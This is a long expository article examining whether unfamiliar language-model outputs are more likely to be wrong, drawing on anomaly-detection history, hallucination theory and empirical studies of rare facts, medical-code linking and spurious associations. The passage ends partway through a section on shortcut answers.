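# Are unfamiliar language-model outputs more likely to be wrong than familiar ones?

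## What makes an output unfamiliar, and why would that make it wrong?

Novelty-first review is a way of choosing which language-model outputs human experts should check. A program scores each new output by how little it resembles a body of earlier text, then sends the highest-scoring outputs to the experts. The method assumes that an output unlike earlier text is more likely to be wrong. Computer security has used a closely related assumption since the 1980s, and some of the sharpest criticism of it comes from that field.

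An output's novelty, confidence and correctness are easy to confuse. Novelty depends on how the output compares with other text, confidence on the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced, and correctness on the facts. Reviewing the most novel outputs first makes sense only if novelty is a usable sign of error.

### How a model answers, and why experts see few of the answers

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To answer a question, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, recomputes the probabilities, and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers that determine these probabilities, often billions of them, so that the model gives high probability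 to the actual next token throughout a very large collection of text. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with known results. Unless they also attach a search engine or some other tool, no step compares the finished answer with the facts.

Experts have to check the outputs, and they are slow. Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers a day and employs ten experts who each take five minutes to check one. In an eight-hour day they can check 960, just under 1 percent. The number of outputs that experts can check is the review budget. To choose those outputs well, the service needs a signal that takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the right answers.

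Some work is also too long or intricate for experts to determine whether it is correct. After years of review, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Hales turned to a computer to check it. Lawyers' clients and hospitals have no such program for checking legal opinions or summaries of patients' notes.

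### Unfamiliar compared with what?

An output is unfamiliar, or novel, if it is very different from a reference set or rare in it. The reference set is the body of text or past outputs used for comparison. A novelty score is a number that rises as an output becomes less like the reference set. Changing the reference set can make a novel output ordinary.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, took a model's entire training text as the reference set. Their method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. They define the novelty of an output $y$ as

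$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{C}} \left(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\right)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the training text, $d$ is a document in it and $\phi$ is the embedding. The cosine equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so the formula gives the distance from the output to the single most similar document. The calculation was possible because SmolLM, the family of small models that they studied, has public training text. The embeddings and indexes for it take up about 20 terabytes. Developers of the largest commercial models keep their training text private, and anyone reviewing the outputs of those models needs a different reference set.

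*GENIE* (2026) scores a story's novelty by its average dissimilarity to a population of other answers that the user chooses. In the main experiment, this population was 3,404 stories by 21 models. Each feature gets a separate score, so a story can have an unusual setting and a commonplace plot. An average can make an output look unusual even when a comparison with its nearest neighbour would show that it is a copy. Suppose the population has four texts, one identical to the output and three with a dissimilarity of 0.9 to it. The dissimilarity to the nearest text is 0, which makes the output a copy, but the average is (0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4, or about 0.68, which makes it fairly unusual.

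Whether an output counts as unfamiliar also depends on how likeness is measured. A program that counts shared runs of words will treat a paraphrase as new, and Davydov and colleagues point out that this gets worse with length, since long passages rarely share exact wording even when they share all their content. Other novelty scores use the model's internal representation of a text, which is the long list of numbers that each of its layers produces while processing that text. Density-based estimators, for example, measure how far an output's internal representation lies from those of a reference set.

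The same problem arises in mathematics, where no embeddings are involved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, and AI systems have begun to solve some of them. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had proved Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the proof, reports that a forum participant with a record of finding forgotten solutions searched for an earlier one and found none, but it acknowledges that one may still exist. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a public register that sorts such results partly by whether anyone has found comparable literature. For about two dozen of them, the literature was found only afterwards. Finding earlier literature makes a proof less novel but doesn't affect whether it is correct.

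People may call an output unfamiliar for any of three reasons. The question may be unlike the questions and text in the model's training data. Researchers call a question out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data. The answer may be unlike the training text, whatever the question was. Or the answer may be unlike the answers that experts have already checked, which might be a few thousand items from one service.

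"No" is a very familiar answer, even when a model gives it to a question that nobody has asked before. The first French answer in an archive of English ones is unusual compared with the rest of the archive but ordinary compared with the web. Archives also contain errors that experts have found, and unless someone removes them, a repeat of a known error will count as familiar.

Some of an answer's novelty comes from the prompt, though. Davydov and colleagues had the SmolLM models write with no context and also continue 1,000-token passages from documents outside the training text. The continuations were further from the training text.

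### Familiarity and confidence

Confidence can be calculated from the model's own probabilities, without a reference set. A common measure is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, where a token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, and the average is −0.34. An average of 0 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1.

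Training raises the probability of common text, so familiar answers often get high confidence. Simple requests are enough to separate the two:

- **Familiar and confident.** A user asks for the capital of France, and a capable model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris".
- **Familiar and unconfident.** A user asks for the name of any European city. The model produces "Lisbon" with a low probability, because dozens of other cities would have done as well.
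- **Unfamiliar and confident.** A user asks the model to repeat a random string of twenty letters. The string has almost certainly never occurred before, yet the model gives each letter a probability close to 1.
- **Unfamiliar and unconfident.** A user asks for the middle name of someone who appears once in the training text. The model spreads its probability over many names and produces a sentence that exists nowhere else.

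"Lisbon" is a good answer despite its low probability. A confident error, by contrast, is a wrong output that the model gives high probability or repeats when asked again. Such an error may be familiar or novel.

### Four cells

Crossing novelty with correctness gives four cells. With ordinary web text as the reference set, one output for each might be:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." |
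| **Novel** | The machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, November 2026 | "Canberra became the capital of Australia in 1374, by a vote of its lighthouse keepers." |

Novelty-first review works well if most wrong outputs are unfamiliar (the bottom row) and most right ones are familiar (the top row). It will miss the Sydney answer because that mistake is common.

The Riemann Hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every logical step. A day later the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens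 of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

How much of this proof counts as a language model's output depends on Alpöge's own account. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude, Anthropic's model, "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports him saying that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. A review queue that put the most novel outputs first would have ranked this proof near the top, even though the experts could not have read it.

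Correct answers this novel are rare. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an AI agent on 353 open Erdős problems, with Lean checking the proofs, and it resolved 9. Without such a checker, readers would also see the failed proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on translating proofs into Lean, cites a sweep of Erdős problems in which Google DeepMind graded 200 candidate solutions and found 13 (6.5 percent) "meaningfully correct". Some of the rest may be valid proofs that answer a trivial reading of the problem. Even so, the result supports the idea that novelty and error go together on open problems. It cannot show that novelty caused the errors, because open problems are also hard.

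Nonsensical outputs also support the idea that unfamiliar outputs are more likely to be wrong. Davydov and colleagues warn that a nonsensical output is trivially novel, and they kept only the correct answers in their tests on mathematics and question answering. The *GENIE* researchers discarded incoherent stories because these can get artificially high scores. Both groups filtered their outputs because some of the most novel text is nonsense. But anyone can spot nonsense, so sending it to experts uses their time on the errors that least require expertise.

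To measure how well a score sorts wrong outputs from right ones, researchers often use the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Take five outputs with these novelty scores:

| Output | Novelty score | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
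| C | 0.5 | right |
| D | 0.4 | wrong |
| E | 0.2 | right |

Two wrong outputs and three right ones make six pairs, each pairing a wrong output with a right one. A scores higher than B, C and E, and D scores higher than E only, so four pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 means every wrong output scores above every right one, and a value below 0.5 means the wrong outputs tend to look more familiar than the right ones. The AUROC describes the whole ranking, but experts see only the top of it, so a later section uses other measures of what a limited review finds.

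### Where the assumption came from

Machine learning theory gives a sound reason to worry about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose developers test a finished model on $n$ questions drawn independently from the same source as the questions it will be asked in use. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true error rate on that source by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For 1,000 questions and a margin of five percentage points, that bound is about 1.3 percent. The derivation assumes that the new questions come from the same source, so it gives no bound for questions from anywhere else.

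The theorem alone doesn't justify reviewing the most novel outputs first. Its guarantee doesn't cover questions from a new source, but a model may do just as well on them. Nor does the guarantee mean that answers to familiar questions are right. If the true error rate is 20 percent, the inequality still holds, but one in five answers to familiar questions is wrong. The theorem is also about where questions come from, while a score that compares answers with an archive of reviewed answers measures how similar the answers are.

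The other source is computer security. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally, so software could find break-ins by looking for abnormal patterns. This approach doesn't need a list of known attacks, which can include only attacks that somebody has already seen and described. The premise is plausible on a single machine because a given program makes a fairly narrow range of requests to the operating system, and an intruder who takes it over will often need requests that it does not normally make.

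Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, accept that Denning's premise may have been correct in 1987, when the main concern was intrusion on one system, but they object to its use on networks. They list nine assumptions that researchers had carried over with little testing, three of which bear directly on language-model outputs.

Researchers assumed that attacks are rare and look different from normal traffic. On one day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines scanned the network for weak points. They made roughly 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. One widely used classification counts scanning as an attack, and by that definition attacks were the norm that day.

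Researchers also assumed that unusual activity is malicious. Gates and Taylor cite a 2005 study that sorted network anomalies into eight classes, of which only four were potentially malicious. The others included equipment outages and very large but legitimate data transfers.

The third assumption was that clean data exists for learning what is normal. Real traffic contains scans and worms, and a detector that learns from it will treat them as normal. An archive of past model outputs has the same problem if it contains unnoticed errors.

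Gates and Taylor ran no experiment, and their count of attacks depends on including scans, which some network administrators consider a nuisance at most. But their point about false alarms doesn't depend on an experiment or on that count. Even a 1 percent false alarm rate can produce thousands of alerts a day that somebody has to read on a busy network.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why security staff had adopted so few of the anomaly detectors that researchers published. Part of their explanation is that machine learning is good at finding things similar to the examples it was trained on. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity and treats everything else as suspect. This works only if its examples cover nearly everything ordinary, and network traffic is too varied for that.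 They also described a semantic gap between detecting that something is unusual and knowing whether it is an attack, which is what the analyst needs. Sommer and Paxson did not reject the approach, but advised researchers to apply it to narrow, well-understood targets.

The comparison with language models is imperfect. Errors are easier to define than attacks, because what counts as an attack depends partly on site policy. The same activity can be harmless at a university and forbidden at a military base, but the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is false in both places. However, intruders have to work to resemble normal traffic, whereas a language model's text looks probable by construction, even when it is false. By Sommer and Paxson's reasoning, novelty should be most useful as a sign of error for a model that does one repetitive job, such as filling in a single type of form,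 and least useful for a general chatbot.

In 1987, Denning left open whether anyone can distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from those with other causes, and whether a significant share of intrusions never looks abnormal. Nineteen years later, Gates and Taylor wrote that the field had not tried to answer either question.

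## When does unfamiliarity go with error?

A question similar to Denning's open questions is whether language models make more errors on subjects that their training text rarely covers. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, and most measurements support it. But nearly all of them concern unfamiliar questions, whereas novelty-first review is meant to find unfamiliar answers.

### Judging statements and making them

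Kalai, Nachum and colleagues showed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Their argument covers base models, which have had no training beyond learning from a large collection of text, and assumes that this text contains no errors.

A finite set of plausible statements consists of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to the errors. A separate test measures how well the model can tell valid statements from errors. Half the time, the test draws a valid statement, choosing each one as often as it occurs in the training text. The other half of the time, it draws an error at random. The model's probabilities can be used to classify each statement, by accepting it as valid if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$,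 where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors. The share of statements that this rule misclassifies is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid".

The rule can accept a false statement or reject a true one, and both mistakes imply that the model generates errors. Every false statement that the rule accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If the rule accepts a tenth of all the errors, the model must therefore produce errors at least a tenth of the time. Suppose instead that the rule rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text. A model whose probabilities match the text overall will also put about a tenth of its own probability on statements below the threshold. True statements can absorb very little of that if errors greatly outnumber them, so most of it falls on errors. Adding the two together gives

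$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The 2 is there because true and false statements each make up half of the quiz. The fraction is the largest total probability that true statements below the threshold can have. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the training text gives them. Standard training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its training score by scaling all those probabilities up or down together.

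For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. The model knows the format and gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the rule rejects every date. It is correct about the false dates and wrong about the true one, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. Here $\delta$ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 percent.

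### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues call a birthday an arbitrary fact because a model cannot work it out from anything else in the text. They derived a lower bound on the error rate for such facts from the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, $N$. If ten training examples state Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and two local politicians' once each, the singleton rate is 2/10.

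Counting facts that appear once is based on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher sees ten birds, and two of them belong to species seen only once, there is about a 20 percent chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, the share of birthdays that appear once in the text is roughly how often the model will be asked about a birthday it has never seen. The model may well have memorised the two politicians' birthdays, but it makes errors on people missing from the text.

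With at least 99 percent probability,

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364. The last term allows for chance in which examples the training data happens to include. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and $\delta$ = 0, the floor depends heavily on the amount of data:

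| Training examples | Allowance for wrong answers | Allowance for chance | Floor on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 1,544% | none |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |

The formula gives no useful floor for ten examples, but for 100 million the floor is close to the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that, with the same data, would err at most 20.1 percent of the time, so the floor is almost as high as it could be.

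A model can get below this floor by answering "I don't know" to every question it has not seen. That makes $\delta$ large, and base models trained in the standard way don't do it. Later training could teach a model to do so, but Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring on the tests developers care about discourages it. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so on those nine a guess always has a better expected score.

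Rarity is only one cause of error in Kalai and colleagues' account. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. They attribute this mistake to the model, because models process text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

The theorem is the strongest argument for linking unfamiliarity with error, but it concerns questions that are unlike the training data, so it is less useful to someone who sees only the answers. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. They are ordinary dates in the requested format, and they would look familiar next to an archive of reviewed birthdays. A novelty score would be high for these answers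 only if it measured whether the training text contains anything about this person's birthday.

### Rare subjects

Researchers had already seen the pattern in real models. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) used software to estimate how often training text mentions different people, places and things, and matched these counts to existing sets of trivia and search-engine questions. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant training documents, according to the summary in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026). Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that the popularity of the subject predicts whether a model's memory is reliable, and that giving the model retrieved documents helps most with rare facts.

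Later studies used small models with public training text, which makes counting easier. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the training documents that contained a verified answer to each question. Nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with 51 or more such documents as on questions with one to five. When the model also received a passage containing the answer, its accuracy depended much less on the count, especially for one of the two question sets.

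How familiar a question is to a model seems to depend on its wording as well as its subject. A person may be famous under one name and obscure under another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the open model Pythia-12B was more accurate about people and things mentioned more often in its training text. Accuracy also rose, but less strongly, with how often the text used that written form of the name. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that a model recognises a fact more readily when the statement goes from a common subject to a rare object than when the same fact is reversed. A question about a famous city's obscure twin town may therefore be easier than a question about the obscure town's famous twin.

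These studies measured how familiar the question's subject or the correct answer was, but not how familiar the model's own answer was. Researchers have also tried to detect errors by counting word sequences from both prompts and answers, as in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025). Frequency doesn't explain every error, since a model can know each part of an answer and still choose a wrong name with stronger associations.

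### Rare subjects in recent models

The gap has shrunk in larger models, but it has not gone away. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a model as having stored a fact if it could complete the fact from the preceding Wikipedia text, and as knowing the fact if it answered each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the order of the Wikipedia text and two reversed it.

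Calderon and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro on rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of pages, and popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth. The model had stored 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled only 63.3 percent of the rare ones, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. That gap of about 21 percentage points narrowed to 12.5 when the model generated intermediate text before answering.

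Thinking reduced the failures but left them more concentrated on rare facts. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed on 36.7 percent of the rare facts that it had stored and 15.4 percent of the popular ones, a ratio of 2.4. With thinking, the reported gains imply rates of 16.6 percent and 4.1 percent, a ratio of four. The ratio matters more than the difference in percentage points to someone deciding what to check. A model that fails even one of the four questions doesn't count as knowing the fact, so these are not error rates for single answers.

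Unfamiliar wording made no significant difference in 104 statistical tests by Calderon and colleagues, who asked each question once in words close to Wikipedia's and once in natural phrasing. But GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74 percent when the question reversed it. A novelty score that responds to unusual phrasing would therefore not have helped predict errors here, and it could miss reversed questions, which may contain only common words.

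Longer answers show a similar pattern. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, from the Rio Grande to the Pequonnock River in Connecticut. A program split each answer into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The share of GPT-5's claims for which it found support ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones. Some of that gap may come from the checking, because Wikipedia covers obscure rivers in less detail and true claims missing from it count as unsupported. The researchers tried to limit this by leaving out very short articles and adding pages that link to the rare subjects.

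Strong models may also fail on rare facts by leaving things out. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts, where each question has more than one correct answer. The strongest models nearly always gave at least one verified answer, but the best of them, Kimi-K3, gave a complete answer only 52 percent of the time. The paper included no popular facts for comparison, so the result can't show whether rarity caused the omissions.

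### When the model chooses what to say

The pattern can reverse when nobody asks a specific question. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, told models to list every fact they knew about a subject and had another model check a sample of the statements against Wikipedia and web pages. They measured popularity by the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts. These are the shares of statements that the reference pages supported:

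| Model | Fewer than 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |

DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular subjects, consistent with the earlier studies, but GPT-5.4 did worse. Each figure comes from 500 statements, so a difference of three points, like Llama 4 Scout's, could easily be due to chance. The differences for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 are probably too large for chance to explain.

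GPT-5.4 probably got this result because it listed fewer facts about subjects it knew little about. The prompt told models to return an empty list for an unknown subject, five or ten facts for an obscure one and 50 to 100 or more for a very popular one. Listing 100 facts about Paris requires going well beyond the obvious ones. In another experiment, asking GPT-5.4 for longer lists lowered the share of supported statements from 65.9 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Many of the unsupported statements may be true, since the reference pages in the main 20-model experiment contradicted only 7 percent of statements and neither supported nor contradicted about 44 percent.

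Giordano and Razniewski also asked models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait" and the "National Archive of Future Events". GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 78 of them and made 213 statements about the other 22. DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 statements about 43 of them, and Llama 4 Scout made 617 about 91. Every statement about these subjects is false, so here an unfamiliar subject always indicates error. But models that decline to answer such questions more often leave fewer of these errors for a reviewer to find.

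### Familiar answers

*The Shared Word* comes closer to measuring the answer. For this study, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 Dutch test puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one word. "Advocaat", for example, is a football coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for a lawyer. The models were generally more accurate on puzzles whose answers appear more often in Dutch news. The rank correlation was 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. For people attempting the same puzzles, it was 0.34. The models' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.10 with the average frequency of the words in the clues.

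It is tempting to conclude that rare answers are more likely to be wrong. But van Noord and Voors measured the frequency of the correct answer, not of the answer that a model gave, and the two can point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a strong preference for common words and attempts 100 puzzles:

| | Model gives a common word | Model gives a rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is common (50 puzzles) | 50 answers, 40 right | none |
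| Correct answer is rare (50 puzzles) | 40 answers, none right | 10 answers, 8 right |

In this invented example, the model solves 80 percent of the puzzles with common answers and 16 percent of those with rare answers. But 50 of the 90 common words it gives are wrong (56 percent), compared with 2 of the 10 rare words (20 percent), so someone who checked the rare words first would find fewer errors. Van Noord and Voors did not report this comparison, but the same problem affects every study that sorts questions by how well known the correct answer is. A model that lacks a rare fact may well give a common one instead.

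### Medical codes

Rarity and error were almost unrelated in a study of medical coding. SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary that gives diseases, symptoms and procedures their own numerical codes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hospital discharge notes with the medical phrases marked, and asked for the code for each phrase. Between 13.6 and 19.3 percent of the codes were hallucinations, meaning that they did not exist in the current US edition of SNOMED CT.

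The correlation between how common a concept is and how often models invented a code for it was −0.0386, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 0.15 percent of the variation. The frequency of the exact phrase had no significant correlation with invented codes. Models were slightly more likely to invent codes for more specific concepts, which Born and colleagues think are rarer in training data, but that correlation was also weak, at 0.09.

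This result doesn't refute the studies of rare facts. Born and colleagues counted concepts in 100,000 hospital notes, which may not resemble the models' training text. They also correlated the hallucination rate with raw frequency, and a few extremely common concepts can hide a relationship. The Pythia study reduced this problem by using the logarithm of frequency. Born and colleagues' measure of hallucination also leaves out real codes that belong to a different concept.

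Looking up a code is also a different task from recalling a fact. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were mostly abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. Doctors write these constantly but rarely write the SNOMED code beside them, so the frequency of a phrase tells us little about how well a model has learned its code. The code is also as arbitrary as a birthday but much longer, and a single wrong digit makes it wrong. When Born and colleagues instead let the models choose from five real candidates for each phrase, invented codes almost vanished, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each of the two Claude models.

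For this task, the official list of codes is an excellent reference set. Any code missing from the list is wrong by definition, and a program can find it without an expert. Often the program doesn't need the list either, because the last digit of every SNOMED code is a check digit calculated from the others. In most of the experiments, more than 99 percent of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. The choice of list matters, though. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered "MCV" with 787-2, which is missing from SNOMED CT but is the right code for MCV in LOINC, a different medical vocabulary.

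Even this nearly ideal novelty check would miss most of the mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the expected code for 45.3 percent of the phrases. The other 54.7 percent of its answers counted as wrong, but only 13.6 percent of all its answers were codes that don't exist. The check would therefore find a quarter of its errors, compared with a fifth for GPT-5.2 and just under a third for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the remaining errors may be defensible, since much of the answer key came from the researchers' own commercial software, which may use a broader or narrower term. But the rest were real codes attached to the wrong phrases, so comparing them with the official list can't distinguish them from correct answers.

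## How do familiar answers come to be wrong?

A wrong answer can look familiar, as when models attached real medical codes to the wrong phrases. Models can make such mistakes by relying on an association that usually holds, following a common line of thought that the question rules out, giving the answer to a better-known question, or repeating something that many people wrongly believe.

### Associations that usually hold

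Surnames ending in "kov" are common in Russia. A model that has never seen text about a particular Ms Volkov can still guess that she comes from Russia, and will often be right. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) call this kind of link a spurious correlation, because the surname predicts the birthplace without determining it.

To vary how strongly surnames predicted attributes, the researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a full name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ (rho), a person received the value assigned to their surname. Otherwise, a program picked a value at random, so a higher ρ made surnames better predictors.

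Wang and colleagues trained small models on text about 10,000 of these people, then asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 of them and of variants of the same people with different middle names. The training text contained nothing about the variants, so any birthplace a model gave for one counted as a hallucination. The researchers then tested how well five detectors separated the two groups of answers. Three used the model's probabilities, one used the attention scores that reflect how it links words to each other, and one was a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations. Some did well at ρ = 0, but performance dropped sharply as ρ rose, and most were unreliable by ρ = 0.9.

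Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities. Each person's birth city is the one that goes with their surname with probability ρ, and is otherwise picked at random from all 200. If ρ is 0, a model that has learned the data perfectly gives a probability close to 1 to the birth city of someone it has memorised, but only 0.5 percent to any one city for a stranger, so you can tell from the low probability that it is guessing. If ρ is 0.9, it gives the city that goes with the stranger's surname a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/200, or about 90 percent. The model is then almost as confident in its guess as in a memorised fact, and the training text has often paired the guessed city with that surname.

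The experiment overstates the harm in one respect, because the variants don't exist and so no answer about them could be right. If they were real people who followed the same pattern, about 90 percent of the guesses at ρ = 0.9 would be correct. A strong association therefore makes errors rarer, but also harder to find, because the wrong guesses are made with the same confidence as the right ones and look just as familiar.

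Wang and colleagues got the same result when they continued training an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the invented people. They also tried to teach models to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in the training data. As ρ rose, the models refused less often and also recalled fewer facts about people they had seen. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

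They also proved a version of the result for kernel regression, a much simpler learning method that predicts a value from similar examples. In their setup, each example has the label +1 or −1. In some regions 99 percent of the labels agree, and elsewhere each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A method that both memorises its examples and generalises well will make predictions of about +0.98 or −0.98 (0.99 − 0.01 in size) for new examples in the regions where labels mostly agree. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts all of those predictions, including the wrong ones. A method that only memorises would avoid this problem, but it couldn't predict anything new. The proof extends to neural networks only under idealised conditions, so it supports the explanation without establishing it for language models.

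### Associations in larger models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They couldn't control ρ, so they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Their co-occurrence score is the number of articles that mention both, divided by the number that mention at least one. If 100 articles mention the subject of a question, 50 mention the answer and 10 mention both, the score is 10/140, or about 0.07.

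The researchers asked each question ten times, took the most common answer and sorted the questions into five groups by co-occurrence. In groups with higher co-occurrence, models rated their own confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently. The researchers also ran the five detectors on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3. All five detectors did worse as co-occurrence rose, and in the top group most were barely better than guessing.

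Co-occurrence is a rough stand-in for a misleading association. "Paris" and "France" appear together in many articles, and the association is correct. Models may also be right more often when co-occurrence is high, which would justify some of the extra confidence. The detectors' decline is better evidence, since a detector need not get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones just because a group contains fewer errors. But this part of the study did not manipulate the associations, and the questions in the top group may differ from the rest in other ways.

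In one example, the wrong answer was more familiar than the right one. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" had a co-occurrence score of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Adve's name also scored higher with the wrong answer (0.0006 compared with 0.0002). A novelty score based on these figures would have sent the correct answer to the experts before the wrong one.

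### Common paths that override the question

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) uses this example in a formal account of such errors.

In their account, a model picks up a cue in the prompt, which they call a key, and connects it to a way of answering, which they call a task. The key "50 metres" leads to choosing transport by distance, while "car wash" leads to working out what the errand requires. Hu and colleagues show that under certain assumptions

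$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{f_{\text{short}}}{f_{\text{corr}}} \times \frac{q_{\text{short}}}{q_{\text{corr}}}$$

where each $f$ is how common a pairing of key and task is in the training text, each $q$ is the probability that the pairing leads to its own answer, and ≳ means "approximately at least". The labels "short" and "corr" stand for the shortcut pairing and the correct one. Suppose the shortcut pairing is nine times as common as the correct one, and each leads to its own answer with the same probability. The ratio is then 9, and the model recommends walking about 90 percent of the time.

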